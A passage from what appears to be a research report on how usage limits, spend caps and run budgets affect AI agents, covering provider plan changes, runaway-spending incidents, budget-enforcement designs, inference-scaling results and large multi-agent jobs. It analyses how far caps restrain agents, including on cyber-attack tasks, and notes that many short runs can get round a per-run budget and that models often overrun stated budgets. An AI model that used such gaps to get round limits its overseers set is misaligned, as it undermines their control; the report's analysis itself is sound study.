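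The plan never took effect, although many articles from May and early June describe it as settled. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that the company paused the change on 15 June and that these uses still count against ordinary subscription limits. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic said it was reworking the plan "to better support how users build with Claude subscriptions" and would give notice before any future change.

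In October, Anthropic introduced API credits for the two Max plans, the same size as in its earlier proposal but on top of the subscription allowance. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 a month for Max, up to $500 for a whole team, and nothing for Pro. Subscribers can claim the credit after seven days on the plan. When it runs out, API requests stop until the next month unless the organisation has bought more credit. Within five months, Anthropic had gone from proposing a smaller allowance for agents to providing a larger one, at least for customers on the more expensive plans.

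### Higher limits for verified accounts

On 30 October 2026, Anthropic renamed its $200 plan Ultra and removed the five-hour limit for subscribers with verified accounts. Their weekly limit stayed the same. By the end of November, Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* was advertising Ultra as the plan "for your longest tasks", with ten times Pro's weekly usage. This partly fulfils the company's promise, made 15 months earlier, to support long-running use.

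Removing the five-hour limit mostly helps people whose long jobs used to stop partway through, according to *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha. The article adds that Ultra is not unlimited, since Anthropic can still impose other limits to manage load. The five-hour limit did spread the work out, though, and without it a faulty group of agents can use up a week's allowance in one burst.

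Anthropic initially removed the five-hour limit for most existing subscribers, who did not have to do anything. Newer accounts keep the limit until they complete verification. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026) both report that Anthropic requires this to prevent fraud and abuse.

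This resembles the 14-day wait of 2024, the Evaluation tier and the seven-day wait for API credits. In each case, Anthropic gives a new customer less and loosens the limit once the account has some history or has passed a check. Such rules could make it harder to get extra usage by opening many accounts, but they do little to restrain an established customer's agents.

### Other coding products

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, changed its plans in 2025 from a fixed number of requests to limits on use within a given period. In the company forum thread *I don't really get ULTRA Plan*, an apparent employee said that most users would not notice the limits. People who used background agents or worked in several tabs at once would probably reach them quickly, and could move to a more expensive plan with higher limits. As at Anthropic, the limits affected autonomous use because of its volume,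 and customers could pay to raise them.

Google's coding product Antigravity appears to have replaced the five-hour limit on its top plan with a weekly one. In *Why is "No weekly rate limit" no longer true?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a subscriber complained that the allowance for Claude models would take more than two days to refresh, although the plan promised no weekly limit. Another user later wrote that Google had changed the description to "Highest weekly rate limits". Google gives no reason in the thread, so its motive is unclear.

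### Risk or capacity

A shortage of capacity and the cost of serving heavy users at a flat price explain providers' changes to their limits much better than the danger of autonomous agents does. Customers could usually buy more use, and Anthropic raised several limits on the day it announced its deal with SpaceX for data-centre capacity. Neither would be expected if providers had tightened limits because agents were dangerous. Anthropic also loosened limits while releasing more capable models, and removed the five-hour limit from the plan it sells for long tasks.

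The restrictions on new accounts are meant to prevent fraud, and the weekly limits were partly justified by account sharing and resale. These are concerns about misuse rather than about agents acting without supervision. In the documents named above, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives the danger of unsupervised agents as a reason for capping tokens, requests or spending. Words such as "misuse" and "abuse" are broad enough to include that danger, and the companies may have reasons they do not publish. OpenAI's advice to review heavy users is the closest to addressing it, but leaves the decision to developers.

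In October 2026, Anthropic began testing Claude Duet, an assistant that keeps working after the user leaves. According to Soha, Duet asks for approval before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes data. Its use counts towards the subscriber's existing allowance, but Anthropic manages the risks by limiting what Duet may do, not through the quota.

A provider's reason for setting a limit affects how long the limit will last. Anthropic's weekly limits of 2025 restricted round-the-clock agents, even if the company introduced them mainly to protect its servers, but limits set because computing capacity is scarce loosen when capacity grows. When Anthropic announced the SpaceX deal, which brought just over 300 megawatts, it also expected nearly 1,000 megawatts of new capacity from Amazon by the end of 2026 and the first part of a 5,000-megawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom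 in 2027. Its limits are likely to loosen further unless demand grows as fast.

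## Runaway spending and whether hard caps stop it

Providers' monthly caps are now often too high to protect customers from runaway spending by their own agents. An organisation on Anthropic's Scale tier can spend $200,000 a month before the company refuses its calls, and a program stuck in a loop can waste a lot of money before reaching that cap. Customers therefore depend on lower limits they set themselves, such as a spend limit on the account or a budget for each run in the agent program. Such limits should work better against runaway bills than against other harms, because the bill grows with every call and the limit applies directly to spending.

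### A catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases between 2023 and 2026 in which agents spent more than their users intended. The cases come from 21 open-source projects, mostly software libraries for building agents.

Khan, an independent researcher, chose projects with at least 1,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub that either offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway spending. Khan then searched their public issue trackers for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", and catalogued a report if it stated a loss or a multiple of normal token use, described a specific mechanism, or was acknowledged by the project's maintainers. This produced 110 entries: the 63 incidents, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

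A second person sorted the reports into the same four categories as Khan (fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request) without seeing Khan's labels. Their agreement was 0.837 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They disagreed most about feature requests, since a question such as "Can we control X?" may also describe a bug. The headline figure of 63 doesn't come directly from these labels. Khan calls it an editorial grouping and says no single filter on the published data reproduces it, so the high agreement is stronger evidence for the labels than for that figure.

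Retry loops are the most common mechanism, accounting for 27 of the 110 entries. An agent repeats a failing step, and each attempt costs money. Another 22 entries concern costs that users could not see properly, and 13 concern text that grows with every step. In 12, the framework had no working overall budget. In 11, an agent handed work to several others at once and they overspent together. Six involve developer settings that the framework silently ignored. These groups are less reliable than the labels. Khan reports a kappa of 0.44 for them, but says elsewhere in the paper that only one person assigned them.

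The biggest loss in the catalogue, reported by a single user, is about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days because Claude Code got stuck in a loop while compressing its history, which it does to save tokens. A later report of the same fault lists at least ten similar reports filed between August and December 2025. In Mastra, a framework for building agents, a component that monitors an agent's work sent up to two million tokens in one call, which would cost $8 at Opus 5.5's price for fresh input.

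Maintainers often fixed such bugs within a day or two of a report, but Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is weak evidence about whether caps work, because people rarely report a loop that a cap stopped early.

The catalogue also can't show how common overruns are, and Khan doesn't claim that it does. It is a convenience sample of public, English-language reports from projects that Khan picked partly because they had such reports, and it leaves out closed products such as Cursor. The number of entries rose from 18 for 2023 to 52 for 2025, but the number of agent projects also grew. As a check, Khan looked at 20 popular agent projects chosen without cost-related keywords and found similar reports in 12. Only one person coded that sample, and Khan had read the full discussion for fewer than half of the reports. Khan also wrote the software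 that the paper tests as a remedy, and so has an interest in the problem looking widespread.

### Why spending passes a cap

An agent program usually tracks a run budget by keeping a running total of spending. Before each call, it compares the total with the cap. After the call, it adds the cost of the tokens the provider reports.

A program can exceed a hard cap because it checks the total before each call but updates it afterward. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) points out that the program learns what a call used only after the call finishes, because nobody knows in advance how much the model will write. Even when an answer arrives piece by piece, the final count normally comes at the end. If the total is one cent below the cap, the program allows another call, however expensive it turns out to be.

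If the cap is *B*, each call costs at most *c*, and up to *k* calls can be in progress at once, spending can reach almost *B* + *kc*. In the worked example on Opus 5.5, a call costs about 3.6 cents, so one agent would pass its cap by at most a few cents and 111 parallel agents by about $4. Calls can cost much more than that. On GPT-6 Astra, a maximum-length answer costs $6.40, so 100 in progress at once could add $640.

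Khan tested five common controls, each with a two-cent cap, on an agent that kept retrying a failed step. Three limited the number of steps or turns and two tracked money, and all five went over the cap in 30 of 30 runs. In a version with a cap of about half a cent, limits on steps let spending reach as much as 14 times the cap, because a step has no fixed price. The controls that tracked money stopped the agent one call too late. One extra call is a large overshoot on a two-cent cap, but it would be less than 0.1% of the $50 cap in the worked example.

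Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The provider charges for this text as output but may not return it, and Khan puts it at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. A program that estimates cost from the visible text will therefore greatly underestimate it. Khan argues that a limit on output length doesn't solve this, because providers bill for reasoning beyond the limit. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, however, the limit a developer sets for OpenAI's models covers both the reasoning and the visible answer. A program that sets aside enough money for the full limit should then be safe with those models, although it will usually set aside far too much.

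**Parallel agents.** When several agents share one balance, they can all read it before any of them updates it. Khan reproduced this with three agents using Claude Haiku 4.5. The cap was 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each call cost 23 units. As a safety margin, the program allowed a call only if at least 31 units were available.

In the faulty version, the program checked the balance for the first agent, found 60 units and sent the call. While it waited for the answer, it checked for the second agent and then the third. The balance still read 60 each time because the program had not yet recorded the earlier calls. All three calls went through and used 69 units in total.

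A correct program uses a lock, which lets only one agent at a time check and change the balance. It reserves the estimated cost before sending the call and refunds any unused amount afterwards. The first agent reserves 31 units, which leaves 29, and the program refuses the other two. Khan also tried dividing the balance among the agents in advance.

| Design | Cap | Agents allowed to call | Average spending | Runs over the cap |
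|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Balance split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Balance split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The 30-to-0 contrast shows how overspending can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. Khan set the model to give nearly identical answers, so the 30 runs provide little more evidence than one would. The faulty version overshoots only when three calls cost more than the cap. Two of the safe designs stayed under the cap by refusing most or all of the work.

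Khan wrote the split version in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects programs that copy a budget or spend it twice. Without that check, a program could give each of ten agents its own copy of a $1 balance and let them spend $10 in total, a worse mistake than a race. A correct cap doesn't require Rust, though. The version with a lock was in Python, and for a single agent a four-line Python counter did as well as Khan's software.

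All these designs rely on the provider to report how many tokens a call used. Khan simulated a provider that reported too few. When the reports were accurate, none of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 did, and the average overshoot across all sessions was about 14% of the cap. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, and the average overshoot was 138%. Checking the total against the provider's own billing record every three calls cut that 138% to 23%. Khan also lists four real reports of missing or wrong usage figures in one framework, and a program that cancels an answer partway through may never receive the final count.

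### The price of caution

Reserving money before each call prevents most of these overshoots, but the program has to reserve enough for the worst case. Khan's default method estimates the input from the length of the text, doubles the estimate for some models as a safety margin, and assumes the answer will be as long as the developer allows. Over 5,190 calls, it reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of about 2.5. A method that learns from earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Asking the provider to count the input tokens first made the reservation almost exact, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

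The program refunds the unused part of each reservation after the call, so a single agent loses little until it nears the end of its budget. In a live test with a cap of five cents, Khan's software completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18. It stopped at 4.04 cents because the remaining fifth or so of the money could not cover another reservation. Parallel agents are affected more, because each call in progress ties up several times what it will cost. When four agents shared the same cap, they made 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls, depending on which of them asked first.

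Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost for models that reason at length. A developer who finds that a $10 budget stops an agent after 50 cents of work may well raise the budget or remove the reservation, and either change weakens the cap.

### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan open their paper with a larger loss, taken from another source. Two agents in a team's four-agent research system began asking each other for clarification in a loop. It ran for eleven days, until the team received a bill for $47,000. The system had no spending limit and nobody was watching its costs.

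Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a written contract that specifies its input, the output it must deliver, the tools it may use, the resources and time it may consume, the test of success and the conditions that end the run. A separate monitor checks consumption after every action and halts the agent when it breaks a limit, whether or not the agent cooperates. When an agent passes work to others, their combined budgets may not exceed its own. They report that eight popular frameworks could all limit steps and at least partly cap tokens, but none had a budget in money or a rule for dividing one among agents.

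Four experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, which are now old models. In the main experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it and asked for revisions. A contract limited the pair to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, while pairs without one had six rounds and no token limit.

With a contract, average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens per problem to 3,461. The variance fell by a factor of 525, which means the standard deviation fell from about 73,000 tokens to 3,200. Without a contract, most runs used few tokens and a few used an enormous number, and a cap is most useful against those few. The agents solved 37 problems with a contract and 42 without. The difference is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

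The token cap can't explain most of that saving, because the average run without a contract already used fewer than 50,000 tokens. The contract also cut the number of rounds and showed the agents their remaining budget. Calls halved and tokens per call fell by about 80%, which could be due to shorter histories, to models writing less in response to the budget information, or to both. The experiment can't separate these causes because it made all the changes at once.

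In the second experiment, three agents researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule for dividing budgets, but that rule covers only the amounts allocated. One agent with an allocation of 40,000 tokens used 56,000, or 40% more, before the monitor stopped it, because the monitor could act only between actions.

The other two experiments were smaller. On 24 crisis-communication tasks, contracts cut token use by 23% at similar quality, and one agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything. On 50 logic puzzles, the share solved rose from 70% to 86% as the contract allowed more time and reasoning.

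### Telling a model its budget

Ye and Tan classify telling a model how much it may use and letting it manage as soft enforcement. This is simpler than imposing a hard cap, but they note earlier findings that models often exceed a stated budget when it is tight.

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested the effect of telling a model its budget separately from the effect of enforcing it. A small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, had up to ten attempts to repair faulty functions and was told after each attempt how many tests its code had passed. In one condition, the prompt stated a total budget of 1,532 tokens but the program didn't enforce it. In others, the program enforced the budget silently, enforced and announced it, or enforced it and added an unrelated sentence as a placebo. Each condition had 544 runs.

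Agents that were told their budget but faced no enforcement used 9,281 tokens on average, six times the budget. Agents that were not told used 10,088, so telling them reduced use by 8%. In 121 runs, agents that had been told the budget continued until they reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, 26 times their budget. When the program enforced the limit, average use was between 602 and 630 tokens.

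Telling agents about an enforced limit didn't help either. They solved 57.9% of the tasks, compared with 60.7% for agents given the unrelated sentence. Showing the remaining tokens before each attempt made no real difference, and neither did an instruction to plan the work and stay within the budget.

However, the test's design made it hard for the model to stay within budget. Without enforcement, the prompt stated the budget but didn't tell the model to stop when the budget ran out, and the program kept asking for another attempt until the code passed, the attempts ran out or the model had sent three replies without code. Nabi and colleagues acknowledge that larger models that use tools and follow instructions better might behave differently.

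*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable programs. The agents knew their budget and had a tool for submitting their work and ending the run, yet 21 of 60 runs ended because the budget ran out. When the researchers repeated those 21 runs with the same stated budget but no cutoff, some agents did much better. Even so, 47 of the 60 results still fell short of what the underlying model could do by answering directly, compared with 48 before the reruns. Poor budget planning was a weakness, but most of the poor results had other causes.

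A model might exceed its budget because it ignores the limit or because it can't tell how much it still needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the second possibility in five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 Instant and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recorded complete runs, then replayed each one step by step. At every step, they asked the model to estimate a range for how much more it would use or to declare that it could not finish.

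In all four kinds of task, all five models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On software problems, the true figure fell inside the model's predicted range between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as more than 70% likely after using 60% of the budget, and gave warning only in the last fifth. Bai and colleagues found that models also forecast poorly before a task starts, and these results show that seeing the work in progress doesn't reliably fix the forecasts.

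A model's own estimates can reduce waste within a budget, even when its warnings come late. Lin and colleagues found that stopping an agent as soon as it judged the task impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But none of these experiments gives a reason to rely on the model to respect the limit without a program that enforces it.

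### Spend limits set with the provider

A developer who doesn't trust the agent program can set a limit with the provider, which neither the program nor a bug in the developer's code can bypass. The provider counts the tokens itself, so missing usage reports and hidden reasoning tokens matter less. Khan considers such limits stronger than anything a developer can build, but coarser. They apply to an account or project, cannot give each agent within one job its own budget, and don't add up spending across several providers.

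OpenAI lets customers set an enforced monthly spend limit for the whole organisation and for each project. When spending reaches either limit, calls fail with error 429, as they do for an ordinary rate limit. The error includes a code that identifies which limit was reached, and there are separate codes for an empty prepaid balance and for the monthly maximum that OpenAI assigns. Access returns at the monthly reset or when someone with the right permissions raises or removes the limit. After a customer reaches Anthropic's monthly limit, access returns in much the same way.

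Anthropic applies a higher tier immediately, but OpenAI warns that changes to its enforced limits can take time to apply and doesn't say how long. The delay matters most when someone lowers a limit to stop a runaway agent. The new limit may not take effect immediately, so they should stop the program itself.

### How much a cap saves

The $47,000 loop cost about $178 an hour if it ran at an even pace. A $500 monthly limit would have stopped it in under three hours. A $200,000 limit would never have stopped it, because a full month at that pace costs about $128,000. The $2,150 loss in Khan's catalogue would also have been below the caps of Anthropic's Scale tier and OpenAI's Launch and Grow tiers. A provider's default cap is too high to catch accidents of this size, so protection depends on customers remembering to set a lower one.

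With such a limit, an accident costs at most the cap plus the cost of any calls in progress, or just the cap if the program reserves enough before each call and the usage reports are accurate. The limit works even if nobody is watching, but it doesn't restrain what the agent does with the money. For the agent in the worked example, a $50 budget pays for nearly 1,400 calls on Opus 5.5, and any one of them could delete a file or send a message to a customer.

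## How much a run budget limits what an agent can achieve

A $50 run budget limits the bill for one run to about $50. It also stops an agent from finishing any task that needs more than $50 of work, unless somebody starts a second run. How much this restrains the agent depends on how many tasks exceed the budget and how well several short runs can replace a long one.

### Success at larger budgets

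In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how an agent's success changes with the number of tokens it may use. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, 5 to 30 million tokens a run, far more than testers usually allow. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit many answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, it learned whether its answers were right.

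For each run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first submitted a correct answer. One long run therefore shows what the agent would have achieved under any smaller budget, assuming the smaller budget would not have changed how it worked. The method is generous because it counts a run as a success even if the agent later replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

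| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
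| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because each of the 12 problems is worth more than 8 percentage points. The gains on software tasks are small because testers already allow large token budgets. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so a cap of 1 million would restrain an agent on those tasks, while a cap of 16 million would hardly matter. On the medical questions, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

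On some benchmarks, tight budgets lower the performance of newer models more than that of older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as budgets grew, while later ones generally kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 short cybersecurity tasks, with up to 50 million tokens a run. All ten were still improving at the cap, and newer models gained more from extra tokens. The tendency for newer models to gain more was weak or absent on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

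### Longer tasks need larger budgets

AISI compared the tokens agents used with the time a skilled person would need, across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The fewest tokens used in any successful run on a task increased with the task's length. The fitted relationship implies that a task twice as long needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a lot. An agent uses millions of tokens on work that takes a person an hour, and billions on work that takes a week.

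A run budget roughly limits the length of task an agent can finish. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models AISI tested had an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million, they reached the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. One simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, and models often failed even with 100 million. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, against a network with no active defenders.

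A modest cut in the budget has much less effect than a drastic one. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. Halving the larger budget would lower the success rate from 30% to about 25%. Lowering it to 5% would require cutting the budget by 96%.

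Budgets that people set to control bills are usually too large to limit what an agent can achieve. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and all cost less than $60. On Opus 5.5, the agent in the worked example gets about 83 million tokens for $50, counting the text it re-reads from the cache. A $50 budget prevents a $2,000 accident but would have interrupted few, if any, of AISI's runs.

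How much a limit restrains an agent also depends on the model. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tracked fifteen agents for an hour each on scientific programming tasks. Between 20 and 60 minutes, the success rate of the agent using OpenAI's Astra rose by 2 points, while that of the agent using Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max rose by 30. A 20-minute limit would have barely lowered Astra's success rate, but it would have made the Qwen agent look unable to do tasks that it could finish with more time.

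### What $300 buys in mathematics

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested an agent on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. The agent had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It had one attempt per conjecture and could spend $300 or work for 72 hours, whichever came first.

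A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two tasks, and four other models solved none. Astra's two solutions cost about $15 for each hour of work. At that rate, a run would use up its budget in 20 hours, so the 72-hour limit made no difference.

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost at more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

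| Conjecture | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of the conjectures every time, always for less than $300. It solved the other three only some of the time and never for less than $300. On those three, the cap seems to have made the agent less capable, though there were too few attempts to rule out a cheaper solution.

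In one run, a pricing error let Astra spend nearly twice the intended $300 per attempt. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the researchers calculated its spending using an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the limit had really spent $545 to $572. Astra disproved conjecture 1 for $405 during that run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the score because it was over budget. Nearly doubling the budget thus added one solution. The budget tool also showed Astra the wrong balance, and Astra might have paced itself differently with the right one.

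For most of the conjectures, a somewhat larger budget would not have helped. Astra made 172 completed attempts on 56 of them and solved none. AI could solve some of them, however. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI does not report how much OpenAI spent, so a stronger model, a larger budget or both could explain the difference.

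### Many short runs

A run budget says nothing about how many runs there may be. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, and runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each run independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.05 and the budget allows *k* = 20 runs, all twenty fail with probability 0.95^20, about 36%, so at least one succeeds about 64% of the time. At $50 a run, the attempts cost at most $1,000 in total.

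The account's spending limit then restrains the agent. Anthropic's $500 cap for the Start tier pays for ten such runs, which give a 40% chance of at least one success. The $200,000 cap for the Scale tier pays for 4,000 runs, which give even an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts a 98% chance of at least one success.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. At the largest total budget, the ten short runs did better on average on all five benchmarks, so cutting the run budget by 90% did not reduce what agents could achieve when they were allowed ten runs. Success rose from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath.

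That result depends on each short run being long enough. On FrontierMath, splitting the tokens helped only once the total reached 9 to 10 million, and on SWE-Bench Pro only above 23 million. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. If a task needs more tokens than a run allows, *p* is zero, and adding more runs won't help.

The formula also assumes that *p* is the same for every task and every attempt. Suppose an agent solves 5% of a set of problems on its first try. If it has a 5% chance on every problem, twenty runs at each will solve about 64% of them. If it always solves the same one problem in twenty and never the others, twenty runs will still solve only 5%. Real problem sets fall between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with repeated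 attempts on a single problem, but much more slowly when averaged over many problems, because some have a tiny chance of success.

In practice, repeated runs solve many of the same problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, on 48 hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six, and together they solved eight, so they had four in common. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved, the runs would have had fewer than one in common on average. The Erdős attempts show a similar pattern. On the 61 conjectures that Astra tried more than once, 14 of its 192 attempts (7%) succeeded, and they solved five conjectures. With an equal chance on each attempt, about a dozen would have been solved.

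Repeated runs are also worth less when nobody can tell which one succeeded. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that running a model many times and keeping the best result is practical only where answers are easy to check. That is true of Lean proofs and software with tests, but not of business plans or medical opinions.

A failed attempt can also change the conditions for the next one. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance that somebody notices it and blocks all later runs. The agent's chance of succeeding before it is blocked is at most about a third, however many runs its account can pay for. Benchmarks don't measure this effect because failed attempts have no consequences in them.

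**Runs that build on each other.** Independent runs don't use what earlier runs found. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) reports an experiment with 15 hard programming tasks and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Independent attempts solved 80% of the tasks with 1,000 tokens and 78% with 5,000, while a single agent that revised its work in response to feedback solved 58% with 1,000 tokens and 93% with 5,000.

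A developer can get some of that benefit despite a run budget by letting each run leave notes and files for the next. The agents in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment worked in a similar way within a single run, because the program summarised the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. None of these experiments tested passing work between separate runs. If this works about as well, a run budget with no cap on the number of runs restrains the agent only if somebody checks its work between runs.

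### Whether later models outgrow a budget

One objection to fixed budgets is that newer models can do more with the same number of tokens, and AISI's tests strongly support it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity task the best models could complete with 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as saying that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "significantly outperformed this trend". At the original pace, models limited to 2.5 million tokens would go from 2-hour tasks to 14-hour tasks in about 13 months. On that estimate, cutting the budget from 50 million tokens to 2.5 million sets agents back by roughly a year.

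A stronger model can be cheaper for the same job, even at higher token prices. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 24% of the time at $93.30 per success, while Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 75% of the time at $11.20 per success.

Token savings explain only part of this progress. McFadyen and colleagues' regressions imply that, on tasks a model could solve, the newest models used about a quarter of the output tokens of the oldest on the cybersecurity tasks, a third fewer on TerminalBench and a fifth fewer on SWE-Bench Pro. They found no clear saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the progress came from newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Greater reliability also makes a budget go further, because an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five solves more tasks for the same money than one that succeeds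 in one out of five, even if each successful run uses as many tokens.

Larger budgets have also become more valuable. AISI estimates that, over the past year, the length of tasks the best models can complete grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. As a result, agents with small budgets are falling further behind what the best models can do with large ones, even though they can do more than before.

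Whether the objection succeeds depends on which tasks the budget should prevent. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons agents use more computing power: they take on larger tasks, and they use more on a given task. A fixed budget keeps restraining agents on the largest tasks, since those need the most tokens, but over time it stops preventing a particular harmful task of a fixed size. If the cybersecurity result held generally, a token budget would have to shrink by about three quarters a year to remain equally restrictive for such a task, and a budget in dollars would have to shrink faster if token prices also fell.

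## What limits did when many agents ran at once

The experiments on run budgets tested agents one at a time, or in separate attempts at the same problem. Since 2025, software developers, AI companies and at least one group of hackers have also run many agents together on real work. Five of these cases have enough public information to examine which limits applied and whether any of them ended the work.

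| Case | Agents | Whose limits applied | What ended the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port of Bun to Rust, May 2026 | About 64 at the peak | Anthropic's internal ones, if any | The new code passed its tests |
| Codex security scan | Several, number unknown | OpenAI's weekly quota for a subscriber | The quota ran out |
| Anthropic's research agents, August 2026 | About 30,000 at a time | Anthropic's internal ones, unpublished | Nothing, since the agents work continuously |
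| GTG-1002 espionage campaign, September 2025 | Groups, number unpublished | Anthropic's limits for customers | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, July 2026 | About 1,200 | OpenAI's token budget for each agent | Not the budgets |

### The port of Bun

Bun is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate its 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 workflows that ran over 11 days. Each was a loop in Claude Code that gave tasks to a group of agents and passed the results between them. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each. In each team of four agents, one wrote the code, two looked for faults and one made the corrections.

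The agents used 5.9 billion tokens of fresh input and 690 million of output, and read 72 billion from the cache. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at API prices. That averages $625 an hour, or nearly $10 per agent-hour if all 64 agents ran the whole time.

Most customers on standard terms could not have paid for this under their monthly caps. The table compares the port's average token use with the current limits for Claude Fable 5.x, the model family Sumner used for much of the work.

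| | Fresh input tokens a minute | Output tokens a minute | How long the monthly cap would pay for the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start tier | 500,000 | 100,000 | 48 minutes |
| Build tier | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | 96 minutes |
| Scale tier | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | 13 days |
| The port, on average | 372,000 | 44,000 | – |

The rate limits would barely have mattered. Even the lowest tier allows the port's average pace, and the middle tier allows a burst at twice that pace. The spend limit would have stopped the job within two hours on either of the lower tiers, but a Scale customer could have finished it in one month with about $35,000 left over. Under the $5,000 cap that applied to Anthropic's highest standard tier in October 2025, the job would have run for eight hours before reaching the limit.

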